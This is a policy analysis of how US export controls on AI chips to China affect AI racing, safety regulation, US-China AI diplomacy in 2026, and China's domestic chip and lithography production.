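American companies may mind losing to each other less than they mind losing to China. The original model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, but the calculation also works if enmity varies. The leader's safety level, s, then can't exceed the lowest value of Δ/e among its rivals. Suppose a Chinese rival is 0.2 behind with enmity of 0.5, which allows s = 0.4. An American rival is only 0.03 behind, but enmity towards it is 0.1, which allows s = 0.3. The lower limit applies, so doubling the lead over China has no effect on safety.

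If enmity between the American companies were 0.05, their rivalry would limit the leader's safety level, s, to 0.6. Doubling the lead over China would then raise s from 0.4 to 0.6, half the improvement the two-team model predicts. The safety benefit of export controls therefore depends partly on how fiercely American companies compete, which the controls do little to change.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a more recent model of competing companies, examines what makes them stop developing AI. In a version where AI remains dangerous after a company stops, companies hold back only if the danger grows as they advance. A severe but constant danger doesn't stop them, and increasing it makes them race for longer because they have less to lose. By that logic, reducing the danger from Chinese AI could encourage American companies to stop earlier. But if a company can end the danger by stopping, as in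 the model's basic version, greater danger always shortens the race.

The American government could get around the objection by slowing all its AI companies together, or the companies could agree to slow down. Their lead over China would then limit how long they could wait without falling behind. Export controls could lengthen that period, but the government or the companies would still have to organise the slowdown.

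A longer lead might make such rules easier to pass, since companies often warn that regulation would help China. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI used this argument against restrictions on copyrighted material. Chinese models were already several months behind at the time, so a lead of that size evidently did not end the argument.

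## Whether the controls make both countries race harder

The calculations about leads treat each country's hostility as fixed, but export controls could increase it. If they do, China may build AI faster or with less care, and the United States may respond in the same way.

### The security dilemma

Researchers in international relations call this kind of spiral a security dilemma. A government that fears a rival acts to protect itself. The rival can't be sure why, or whether a peaceful motive will last, so it prepares for the worst. The first government then takes those preparations as proof that it was right to be afraid. Both countries can end up in more danger even if neither wanted a conflict.

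The US government describes the chip controls as a defence against Chinese military power, but they also apply to companies that make chatbots and shopping apps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that a country racing to AGI prioritises slowing its competitors and not slowing itself down. Chip controls slow a competitor, so Chinese officials could reasonably take them as a sign that the United States is racing. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as a "snowball effect".

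However, retaliating doesn't always mean racing harder. By May 2025, China had restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, according to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by the analyst Paul Triolo in The Cairo Review. That hurt American manufacturers but did nothing to speed up Chinese AI. The controls affect China's ability to race as well as its desire to, so a more determined government may still move more slowly if it has fewer chips.

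The controls would have to provoke a lot of extra Chinese investment to make up for the chip shortage they cause. The largest Chinese companies are investing $102 billion this year. Without controls, they would be as far behind in training compute as they are now if they invested only $48 billion, a sixteenth of what the largest American cloud companies are spending. The controls have therefore reduced China's computing power unless they prompted at least $54 billion of the investment, which is unlikely because these companies also invest to win customers. This calculation doesn't account for safety rules, which a government can relax without buying more chips.

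### Chinese policy before and after October 2022

China had ambitions in chips and AI before the export controls began. The country set its goal for the chip industry in 2014, and a 2017 plan aimed to make it a world leader in AI by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that in October 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China should take the high ground in core AI technologies.

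Chinese officials saw American technology policy as hostile. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of maliciously obstructing other countries' technological development. In April 2025, the month the United States began to require a licence for the H20, Xi urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software, and warned them of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI.

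The best evidence that China relaxed its rules to move faster also dates from July 2023, when its final regulations on generative AI dropped a draft requirement for every service to obtain a licence in advance. The regulations kept security assessments, registration of algorithms and strict limits on content. Abiri sees this as the Chinese version of what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules to get ahead of a rival. He acknowledges that the evidence is more circumstantial for China than for the United States, because Chinese officials deliberate in private.

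ChatGPT could explain the change in Chinese policy just as well as the controls could. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the controls began. China would probably have wanted its own chatbot industry even if its companies could have bought any chip. Comparing Chinese policy before and after 2022 therefore doesn't separate the effects of the controls from those of ChatGPT.

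### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Several researchers argue that China isn't racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, as concluding that people linked to the United States "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of such a race. Rendall and colleagues also see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments had invested relatively little in frontier AI by 2025, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers still published many of their best models.

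Chinese government plans support this view. The country's AI+ Initiative focuses on using AI throughout the economy and never mentions AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. It has made no concerted effort to pool the country's chips, which a state project to build AGI would require. According to one report, it has also kept several hundred thousand H200s waiting in Hong Kong. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would probably have let them in, even if it also wanted to protect its own chipmakers.

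Chinese companies are more ambitious. Transformer reports that the heads of several of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), have said they want to build AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has had that goal in its name since it opened in 2020, two years before the controls. Chinese companies also tried to buy 3.4 million advanced American chips in six months.

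But their statements may not mean what an American would expect. The Chinese term for AGI can also be translated as "general-purpose AI". The institute's head, Zhu Songchun, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI, which he thinks will need a body. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

The lack of a Chinese state project is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the United States has no such project either and its companies have gone further than anyone else. Chinese AI also looks less open than it did when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote. Since 2025, Alibaba has stopped publishing the weights of its best model, and the Ministry of Commerce has drafted export rules that could limit foreign use of China's leading models. Both changes could have commercial or safety motives.

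It is also unclear whether Chinese companies avoid an expensive race because they don't want one or because they can't afford one. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for companies with fewer advanced chips and less money. If she is right, the controls may be one reason China isn't racing, and lifting them could make a race more likely.

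Critics of the controls therefore have to explain why China still isn't racing after four years of them. Triolo thinks the fear of a race is already self-fulfilling, and cites DeepSeek's progress and Huawei's attempt to rebuild the chip supply chain. Rendall and colleagues claim more cautiously that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race takes hold. That could still happen, especially if AI begins to look militarily decisive. So far, though, there is evidence of resentment, trade retaliation and a stronger push for Chinese chips, but not of a state-led rush to superintelligence.

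### The "beat China" argument in American politics

In the United States, the fear of losing to China predates the controls and helped produce them. Transformer traces the fear to China's 2017 plan. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used it to argue against regulation, telling senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment because of China's progress in AI.

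People have since used the argument against many kinds of AI regulation. These are five of the clearest cases.

| Date | What was at stake | How the China argument came in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests before release | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would help China take the lead | The governor vetoed it |
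| January 2025 | President Biden's order on AI safety | David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said DeepSeek's R1 showed that the order had held American companies back | Trump had already revoked the order |
| May 2025 | State AI laws, which a federal bill would have blocked for ten years | Supporters said the country would otherwise lose the race | The House passed the bill, but the ban on state laws was not enacted |
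| May 2026 | A federal order on voluntary testing before release | Trump said it could get in the way of the American lead | He postponed it, but issued a version on 2 June |
| September 2026 | Calls from leading AI companies for a slowdown | Trump said he didn't want to give up the edge over China | He rejected them |

These cases don't show how often the argument decided the outcome. The May 2026 order had other opponents. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* relays a report that Zuckerberg, Sacks and Elon Musk had pushed for the delay, and trade groups feared that testing would reduce profits. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race "a critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government support. Companies that benefit this way would probably talk about China even without the controls.

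The argument also didn't stop the 2026 order for good. The draft would have had companies submit their models between 14 and 90 days before release, according to press reports cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). The version Trump issued 12 days later asks them to allow up to 30 days (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The argument may have helped to shorten the tests.

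### Whether the controls strengthen that argument

Supporters of the controls often justify them by saying that the first country to build AGI could gain lasting dominance. Anyone who believes that will find it hard to accept a safety rule that delays development by even a month. Triolo's essay traces Dario Amodei's shift toward this thinking. In 2017, Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create a "perfect storm" for safety disasters. By 2023, according to Abiri, he was telling Congress that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries. Controls can also make Chinese successes more alarming. DeepSeek's R1 caused a stir partly because it came from a country that was supposed to be short of chips.

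But many people who use China as an argument against regulation also oppose strict controls. Sacks defended the end of Biden's safety order and reportedly lobbied against the 2026 one, yet he would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than push China to make its own. He defines winning as most of the world using American technology, which is a reason to sell more chips. Amodei supports the controls and joined the call for a slowdown in September 2026. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders at OpenAI and Google also supported it.

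The record of the last two administrations also doesn't fit well with the idea that chip controls lead to weaker safety rules. In October 2023, the Biden administration both tightened the controls and ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The Trump administration revoked that order and later allowed sales of H200 chips to China. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the controls, because the two presidents disagreed about regulation in general, but it does show that a government can restrict a rival's access to chips while regulating its own companies.

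### Whether a secure lead would help

Supporters of the controls expect a secure lead to weaken the "beat China" argument over time, even if the debate about the controls strengthened it at first.

Trump's decision to delay the tests in May 2026 counts against this theory. *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he told reporters the United States had "a very substantial lead" and gave that lead as his reason for the delay. He treated the lead as something to protect, rather than as time that could be used for testing. He was still making much the same argument in September, after Kimi K3 had led some commentators to declare that China had caught up, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (ABC News, 2026). Politicians who value a large lead can oppose safety rules for fear of losing it, just as they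 can when they think the lead is too small to risk.

Supporters can answer that a lead of four to eight months isn't secure, and that a lead of several years would change the debate. Nobody has tested this claim, and the controls seem unlikely to produce such a lead. Rendall and colleagues object that a lead helps only if the government cares about safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. The June order created a testing process, which is some evidence against their view of the administration, though the process is voluntary. Voters could matter more than the lead. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that much of Trump's movement favours regulating AI.

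### Evidence that could identify an effect

Measuring how much harder the controls made China race requires estimating what China would have done without them. A researcher could compare China with countries that were also affected by ChatGPT but faced no American chip embargo, such as France or Japan. If Chinese government support for AI grew no faster than theirs after 2022, the controls probably added little. But China is much larger and already had a national AI plan, so no other country is a close match.

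Changes to the controls since 2022 offer another test. The United States tightened them in October 2023, December 2024 and April 2025, then loosened them in December 2025. If the controls make both countries race harder, state spending should rise or safety rules should weaken after each tightening, and the pressure should ease after the loosening. Company spending is harder to interpret, because buyers stock up when they expect a ban. Internal records or interviews with officials would help most, but outsiders rarely get them.

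The American half of the question is easier to study. Researchers could check whether lawmakers who voted against safety rules cited the chip controls, Chinese progress or something else. They could also test the theory of the secure lead directly by giving congressional staff different estimates of the American lead and then asking which safety rules they would support.

Triolo, Abiri and Transformer rely mainly on speeches, plans and lobbying documents, and on the order in which they appeared. This evidence can show that Chinese officials resent American policy and that American companies exploit the fear of China, but not how much of either country's behaviour would stop if the controls were lifted. The same problem affects the claim in Phenomenal World (2025) that chip restrictions were at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it.

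An anecdote in Transformer comes closer to showing how a spiral could work. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. At a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. However, the participant was complaining about the American language of racing, which the United States could drop while keeping its chip export controls.

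The remote-access rule of November 2026 may provide better evidence, because it threatens about a fifth of China's computing power and came after China had four years to react to ChatGPT. If Beijing responds by pooling the country's chips for a few frontier developers or by abandoning its planned safety standards, the case for a spiral will be much stronger. If it mainly buys more Huawei chips, its reaction will look more like a push for self-sufficiency than a race to superintelligence.

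## Trust, bargaining power and later agreements

If neither the United States nor China will slow AI development alone, they could agree to slow it together, or agree on something smaller, such as warning each other about accidents. Chip controls could make an agreement harder to reach, because China would have to trust a government that has spent four years restricting its access to the technology. But they could also help, because China wants them loosened and the United States could ask for limits on AI in return.

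### Trust, leverage and a narrow lead

alesziegler, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the argument about trust. A deal needs both leverage and trust, he says, and the United States already has plenty of leverage from its economic and political power. Trust is scarce on both sides, so a policy that adds leverage and uses up trust makes a deal less likely. He compares AI chips to steel and oil, which armies need but civilians mostly use, and points out that countries usually treat an embargo on such goods as hostile. He also says that he is far from certain of his case.

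Supporters of the controls can answer that China may want a bargain with the United States even if it dislikes the country. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi Jinping's main requests before his September visit to Washington. That request is hard to reconcile with Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200s it can already buy. Chinese officials may care more about newer chips, chipmaking machines or a halt to further restrictions. If so, the United States would win few concessions by offering more H200s.

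The controls also affect how much Washington wants an agreement. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners who start level should call off the race if they can. Similarly, a country that might well lose an AI race has more reason to accept a truce than one that is far ahead.

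This conflicts with the case for a longer American lead. A longer lead would make joint limits less attractive to Washington, and China might refuse a deal that kept it permanently in second place. Goldstein and Salib would rather the two countries built frontier AI in a joint laboratory than have one restrict the other's chips, though they accept that each would worry about the other racing in secret.

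Some Chinese commentators think a narrowing gap has already had this effect. According to Asia Times (2026), they say Washington sought AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. This explanation is flattering to a Chinese audience, and the two presidents had agreed to hold talks in May, two months before Kimi K3 caused alarm in the United States.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

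In November 2023, about a month after the United States tightened its chip controls, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the Commerce Department, which runs the controls, in the American delegation. China sent officials from six bodies, including its foreign ministry, internet regulator and economic planning agency, and neither country's list includes a defence ministry.

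The Chinese delegation used the meeting to state its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression", according to an account published by China's State Council. The Americans complained in turn about China's misuse of AI (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). The meeting produced no decisions and no joint statement, but nobody had expected any, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The controls clearly took up some of the conversation, but there is no sign that they prevented an agreement that day.

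In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. About two weeks later the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls. The two governments then held no official AI talks until 2026, a gap that Xiao (2026) calls remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The memory rule may have contributed to the gap, but Trump also replaced Biden in January 2025 and soon began a trade war with China.

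### The three summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, five months after announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. On 19 May China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then. Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confirmed it only in remarks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

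Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York in September, during their trade consultations. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Both governments announced a channel for AI incidents after Xi's visit to Washington later that week, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel is the most concrete result so far, but the American fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

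The White House also announced a regular dialogue, with the next session due by November. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

The third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, comes closest to testing how new controls affect talks. The Commerce Department had filed its remote-access rule three days earlier, and it took effect on the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry said the restrictions departed from the consensus between the two leaders. It threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi still met Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for a foreign leader since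 taking power in 2012, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed about AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and no major military action left to AI alone (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Centrum.cz reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account covers preventing AI security risks and keeping AI under human control, but not limits on military systems.

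No written statement released after the talks includes the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The presidents could have put it in writing, since on the same day they issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

| Date | Change in American controls | Result on AI | Form of the result |
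|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Tightened in October | Agreement to start talks | Agreed by both presidents |
| May 2024 | No major change | Geneva meeting | Separate accounts, no joint statement |
| November–December 2024 | Tightened two weeks after the statement | Humans to decide on nuclear weapons | Position shared by both presidents |
| April 2025 | Tightened (H20) | No official talks | – |
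| December 2025–May 2026 | Loosened in December (H200) | Agreement in May to resume talks | Chinese announcement, American remarks |
| September 2026 | No major change | Incident channel | Announced by both governments |
| November 2026 | Tightened three days before the summit | Human role in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | American remarks, vaguer Chinese account |

Other talks continued after Shenzhen. Officials discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). But neither government seems to have announced by the end of November that the AI session had taken place. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* had suggested that the dispute over chips might affect that session.

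### Talks without limits

The two governments kept meeting after the United States tightened its controls, which counts against the strongest version of the argument about trust. The meetings provide less evidence on whether the controls prevent a serious agreement, because none of them produced binding limits on what either country may train, build or release, whether the United States had recently tightened or loosened its controls.

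American reluctance may explain the lack of limits better than Chinese distrust does. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Even alesziegler, who thinks the controls do real harm, says neither Biden nor Trump intended to agree to a pause.

Many other things also changed during these years, as the presidents bargained over tariffs, farm goods, Iran and a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. Washington can also choose when to tighten its controls, and may do so when it expects relations with China to survive. If so, the warm welcome in Shenzhen is weak evidence of what a harsher rule would do. Some damage would also be hidden, such as a private decision by Chinese officials never to let American inspectors into a data centre.

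One supporter of the controls doubts that loosening them unilaterally would make an agreement much more likely. alesziegler thinks it would restore some trust, though not as much as if the controls had never existed. Washington eased the controls in December 2025, and Washington and Beijing agreed to resume talks five months later. However, they had already reached a trade truce before the easing, and Beijing has kept out most of the chips that Washington approved.

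There is also some evidence that the controls give Washington leverage. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China needs to stop the spiral of new controls and should negotiate "night and day" before the presidents meet again in December. On her account, tighter controls have made Beijing keener to talk. But the concession she has in mind is for China to hold off on restricting rare earths, not to limit its AI, and using leverage to win concessions on minerals or soybeans does nothing for safety.

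### Whether China would believe an American offer

Suppose the United States offered to lift the controls if China accepted limits on its most powerful AI. Let V be the value of the chips to China and C the cost of the limits. Let a be the chance that China gets and keeps access to the chips if it agrees, and r the chance that it gets them even if it refuses. China gains from agreeing only if:

(a − r) × V > C

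The table uses a cost of 40. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Situation | Chance of chips if China agrees (a) | Chance if it refuses (r) | Value of the chips (V) | Gain from agreeing | China accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both American promises are believable | 0.8 | 0.1 | 100 | 70 | Yes |
| Washington will probably sell anyway | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | No |
| Washington will probably reimpose controls | 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 | 30 | No |
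| China can replace half the value itself | 0.8 | 0.1 | 50 | 35 | No |

American policy since 2022 gives China little reason to expect a high *a*. The United States allowed and later restricted the H800, the H20 and rented chips abroad. None of this broke a promise to China, and a formal agreement would be harder to abandon than a licensing policy. But Chatham House describes Washington's recent policy as "inconsistent and mercurial" even to its allies, with Trump loosening controls while Congress tries to tighten them.

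Trump couldn't guarantee a deal for long either. He has two years left in office, and a new Congress meets in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats were signalling a push for strict controls. A treaty would last longer, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

A promise about AI safety also wouldn't remove the concern about Chinese military power that officially justifies the controls. Bessent defended the chip restrictions on the day he announced the military understanding, and said American companies had to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, concludes that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). If Chinese leaders agree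 with him, they have no reason to expect that restraint would end the controls.

Leverage also requires a low r. The United States gave up some leverage in December 2025, when it allowed H200 sales without announcing any Chinese commitment on AI. Smuggling also raises r, so better enforcement would strengthen the American bargaining position, even if it angered Beijing.

Chatham House's doubts about chips as a bargaining tool mostly concern V. It expects smuggling and better algorithms to weaken the controls, which would make an offer to lift them less valuable over time. Trump made a similar point about older chips, saying China would make its own if America didn't sell them. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", which would give Washington longer to bargain. Evidence that efficient Chinese developers still want more chips also suggests V remains high for now.

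None of this matters much when C is close to zero, as it probably is for a hotline, because China would give up almost nothing by agreeing. It wouldn't need chips as a reward, but it would need to believe that the United States won't misuse what it learns. Distrust is therefore the main obstacle to agreements of this kind, while leverage might help with those that require China to give up more, such as a cap on training. Diplomacy so far has dealt only with agreements that require little.

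The two governments could carry out a deal in stages, so that neither loses much if the other backs out. Who bears the risk would also depend on whether China imports the chips or rents them. China could keep using chips it had already imported, which makes shipments a believable reward but also leaves it with the means to break the agreement. The United States could cut off rented chips at any time, which makes them more useful for enforcement but less believable as a reward. Each stage would also need checks on Chinese compliance, including checks on chips made in China.

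### Negotiating first

alesziegler would reverse the order of American policy. He proposes that the United States first offer China an international framework for regulating AI, and restrict chips only if China refuses. It would state that link openly, as governments did when they sanctioned Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. China would then know exactly why the controls existed and what would end them. If it accepted the framework, the United States would never have to damage the relationship.

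A government that negotiated before restricting sales would give China time to prepare. The 3.4 million American chips that Chinese companies tried to buy by May 2026 would provide about three-quarters as much computing power as China was estimated to have that October. If Washington had approved them all during slow negotiations, a later threat to stop sales would have been much weaker. A short deadline or a temporary cap on purchases would reduce this problem.

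The United States can also no longer follow the proposal exactly, because the controls already exist. The nearest equivalent would be to publish the AI commitments that would lead it to suspend particular controls, and the violations that would lead it to restore them. This might raise *a* and would do little damage to trust, but only if an American government wanted joint limits. When the government doesn't want them, alesziegler would wait and prepare for a better moment rather than try to secure an American lead in the meantime. His advice depends on that moment arriving before AI becomes too dangerous to control.

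Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, asks for much less. She suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, and start by naming emergency contacts and discussing misuse by criminals and terrorists. The November rule went against the first suggestion. Postponing it for a few weeks would have reduced the US computing advantage only slightly, though Chinese companies could have used the extra time to sign more rental contracts.

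## Chinese chip production outside a future agreement

An agreement to limit dangerous AI would have to cover the chips China makes as well as those it buys. Some critics say the export controls are making this harder. Their argument has four steps:

1. By keeping out Nvidia's best chips, the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market.
2. Chinese chipmakers use the sales and experience to improve, until China no longer needs foreign chips.
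3. Foreign suppliers can then no longer count China's chips, locate them or refuse to sell more.
4. A later agreement becomes harder to verify and enforce.

Paul Triolo makes a similar argument in The Cairo Review. He adds to his point about Huawei's supply chain that no guardrails can work worldwide unless the Chinese government and Chinese companies take part.

### What Huawei and its suppliers make

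Epoch AI projects that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together they would have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. That is well above the range Feith cites, perhaps because Epoch AI includes chips with foreign parts.

About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and they provide roughly 43 per cent of the computing power. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and only 240,000 have high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. Many of the processors were also made abroad, at least until recently. Huawei got round the controls to obtain 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported in The Decoder. That would be enough for 1.45 million two-die chips, more than the 1.3 million Ascends SemiAnalysis estimated for 2024 and 2025 combined.

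Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to make its Ascend AI chips. SMIC's best process fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer (the silicon disc chips are made on). SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware.

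Even so, memory limits Huawei more than processors do. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that Huawei's Ascend chips needed at most 20,000. CXMT, China's main memory maker, has struggled to make high-bandwidth memory. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its newest type works, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. As late as 25 November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese company could make high-bandwidth memory in volume. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory may therefore be too high.

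Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory to run out this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. If China's memory industry grew very quickly, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, roughly three to four times all the AI computing power China has now.

### When China could make its own lithography machines

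Chinese factories still depend on ASML's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which are an older type than the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines China can't buy. By exposing each layer several times, a factory can use the best DUV machines to make 7-nanometre chips, which TSMC began producing in 2018.

A state-owned company in Shanghai has started to build immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The machines need more testing, and ASML makes about 130 a year (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). China also finished an EUV prototype in early 2025, but a Reuters investigation summarised by TrendForce (2026) found that it had not yet produced a working chip. A Chinese start-up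 showed an EUV light source in October 2026, but it is still three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*.

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate when China could produce chips commercially on its own lithography machines. Commercial work on EUV began in 1997, and TSMC first used it for 5-nanometre chips in 2020, 23 years later. If serious Chinese work on EUV began between 2015 and 2021, the same pace would lead to commercial production between 2038 and 2044. Comparing China's prototype with ASML's early machines gives an estimate of 2037 to 2039. For large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips on Chinese DUV machines, the same two methods give an estimate of 2032 to 2038.

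These dates depend on the history of one company, ASML. China can avoid ASML's dead ends, hire its former engineers and buy second-hand spare parts, and AI may speed up the research. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects China to have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030, along with EUV machines that are not yet ready for commercial use.

### Earlier forecasts

Past forecasts of Chinese chip production have been wrong in both directions. CXMT had planned to make HBM2, an early generation of high-bandwidth memory, by 2026, but reportedly started in 2024 (Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*). In October 2025, 聯合新聞網's *長鑫高頻寬記憶體 2026年量產* reported that CXMT would mass-produce the later HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027. CXMT missed the HBM3 target but was already preparing limited production of HBM3E in October 2026.

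Forecasts of Huawei's output have been more accurate, and if anything too low. SemiAnalysis expected 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, almost exactly Epoch AI's later estimate. Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips would require about 3 million dies, because each chip contains two. Either Huawei has far exceeded its plan or someone confused dies with chips.

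Huawei also promised its own high-bandwidth memory on the Ascend 950PR (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*). It was producing the chip on schedule in early 2026, but probably with slower memory than promised. So a Chinese company can meet a deadline with a weaker product than it announced.

### How much production the controls added

China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. SMEE, its best-known maker of lithography machines, was founded in 2002. The main state chip fund followed in 2014 and the "Made in China 2025" industrial plan in 2015. China has also protected its chipmakers from competition with Nvidia since the US loosened the controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) notes that China attached conditions to H200 imports to continue its push for self-reliance.

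But the controls probably sped up China's effort to make its own chips. AI Futures Project reports that Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning machines have had very strong sales because of the controls. Epoch AI expects the chip ban to improve Huawei's software too, since developers who have to use its Ascend chips find faults that Huawei can fix. DeepSeek, for example, plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

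Banning AI chip sales to China raises demand for Chinese chips, while banning sales of chipmaking machines or high-bandwidth memory makes those chips harder to produce. The United States has done both, so whether Chinese production rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the chip ban has raised Huawei's output, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the ban brought Huawei's growth forward by one to two years. Without it, Huawei would have made only about 800,000 chips in 2026 (its actual 2025 output) or 507,000 (its 2024 output). At the average performance of this year's chips, the ban would have added 410,000 to 580,000 H100-equivalents to its 2026 output. The true figure could be close to zero, because Beijing might have produced the same growth without the ban. Huawei also can't meet existing demand, so extra customers now do more to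 raise its prices than its output.

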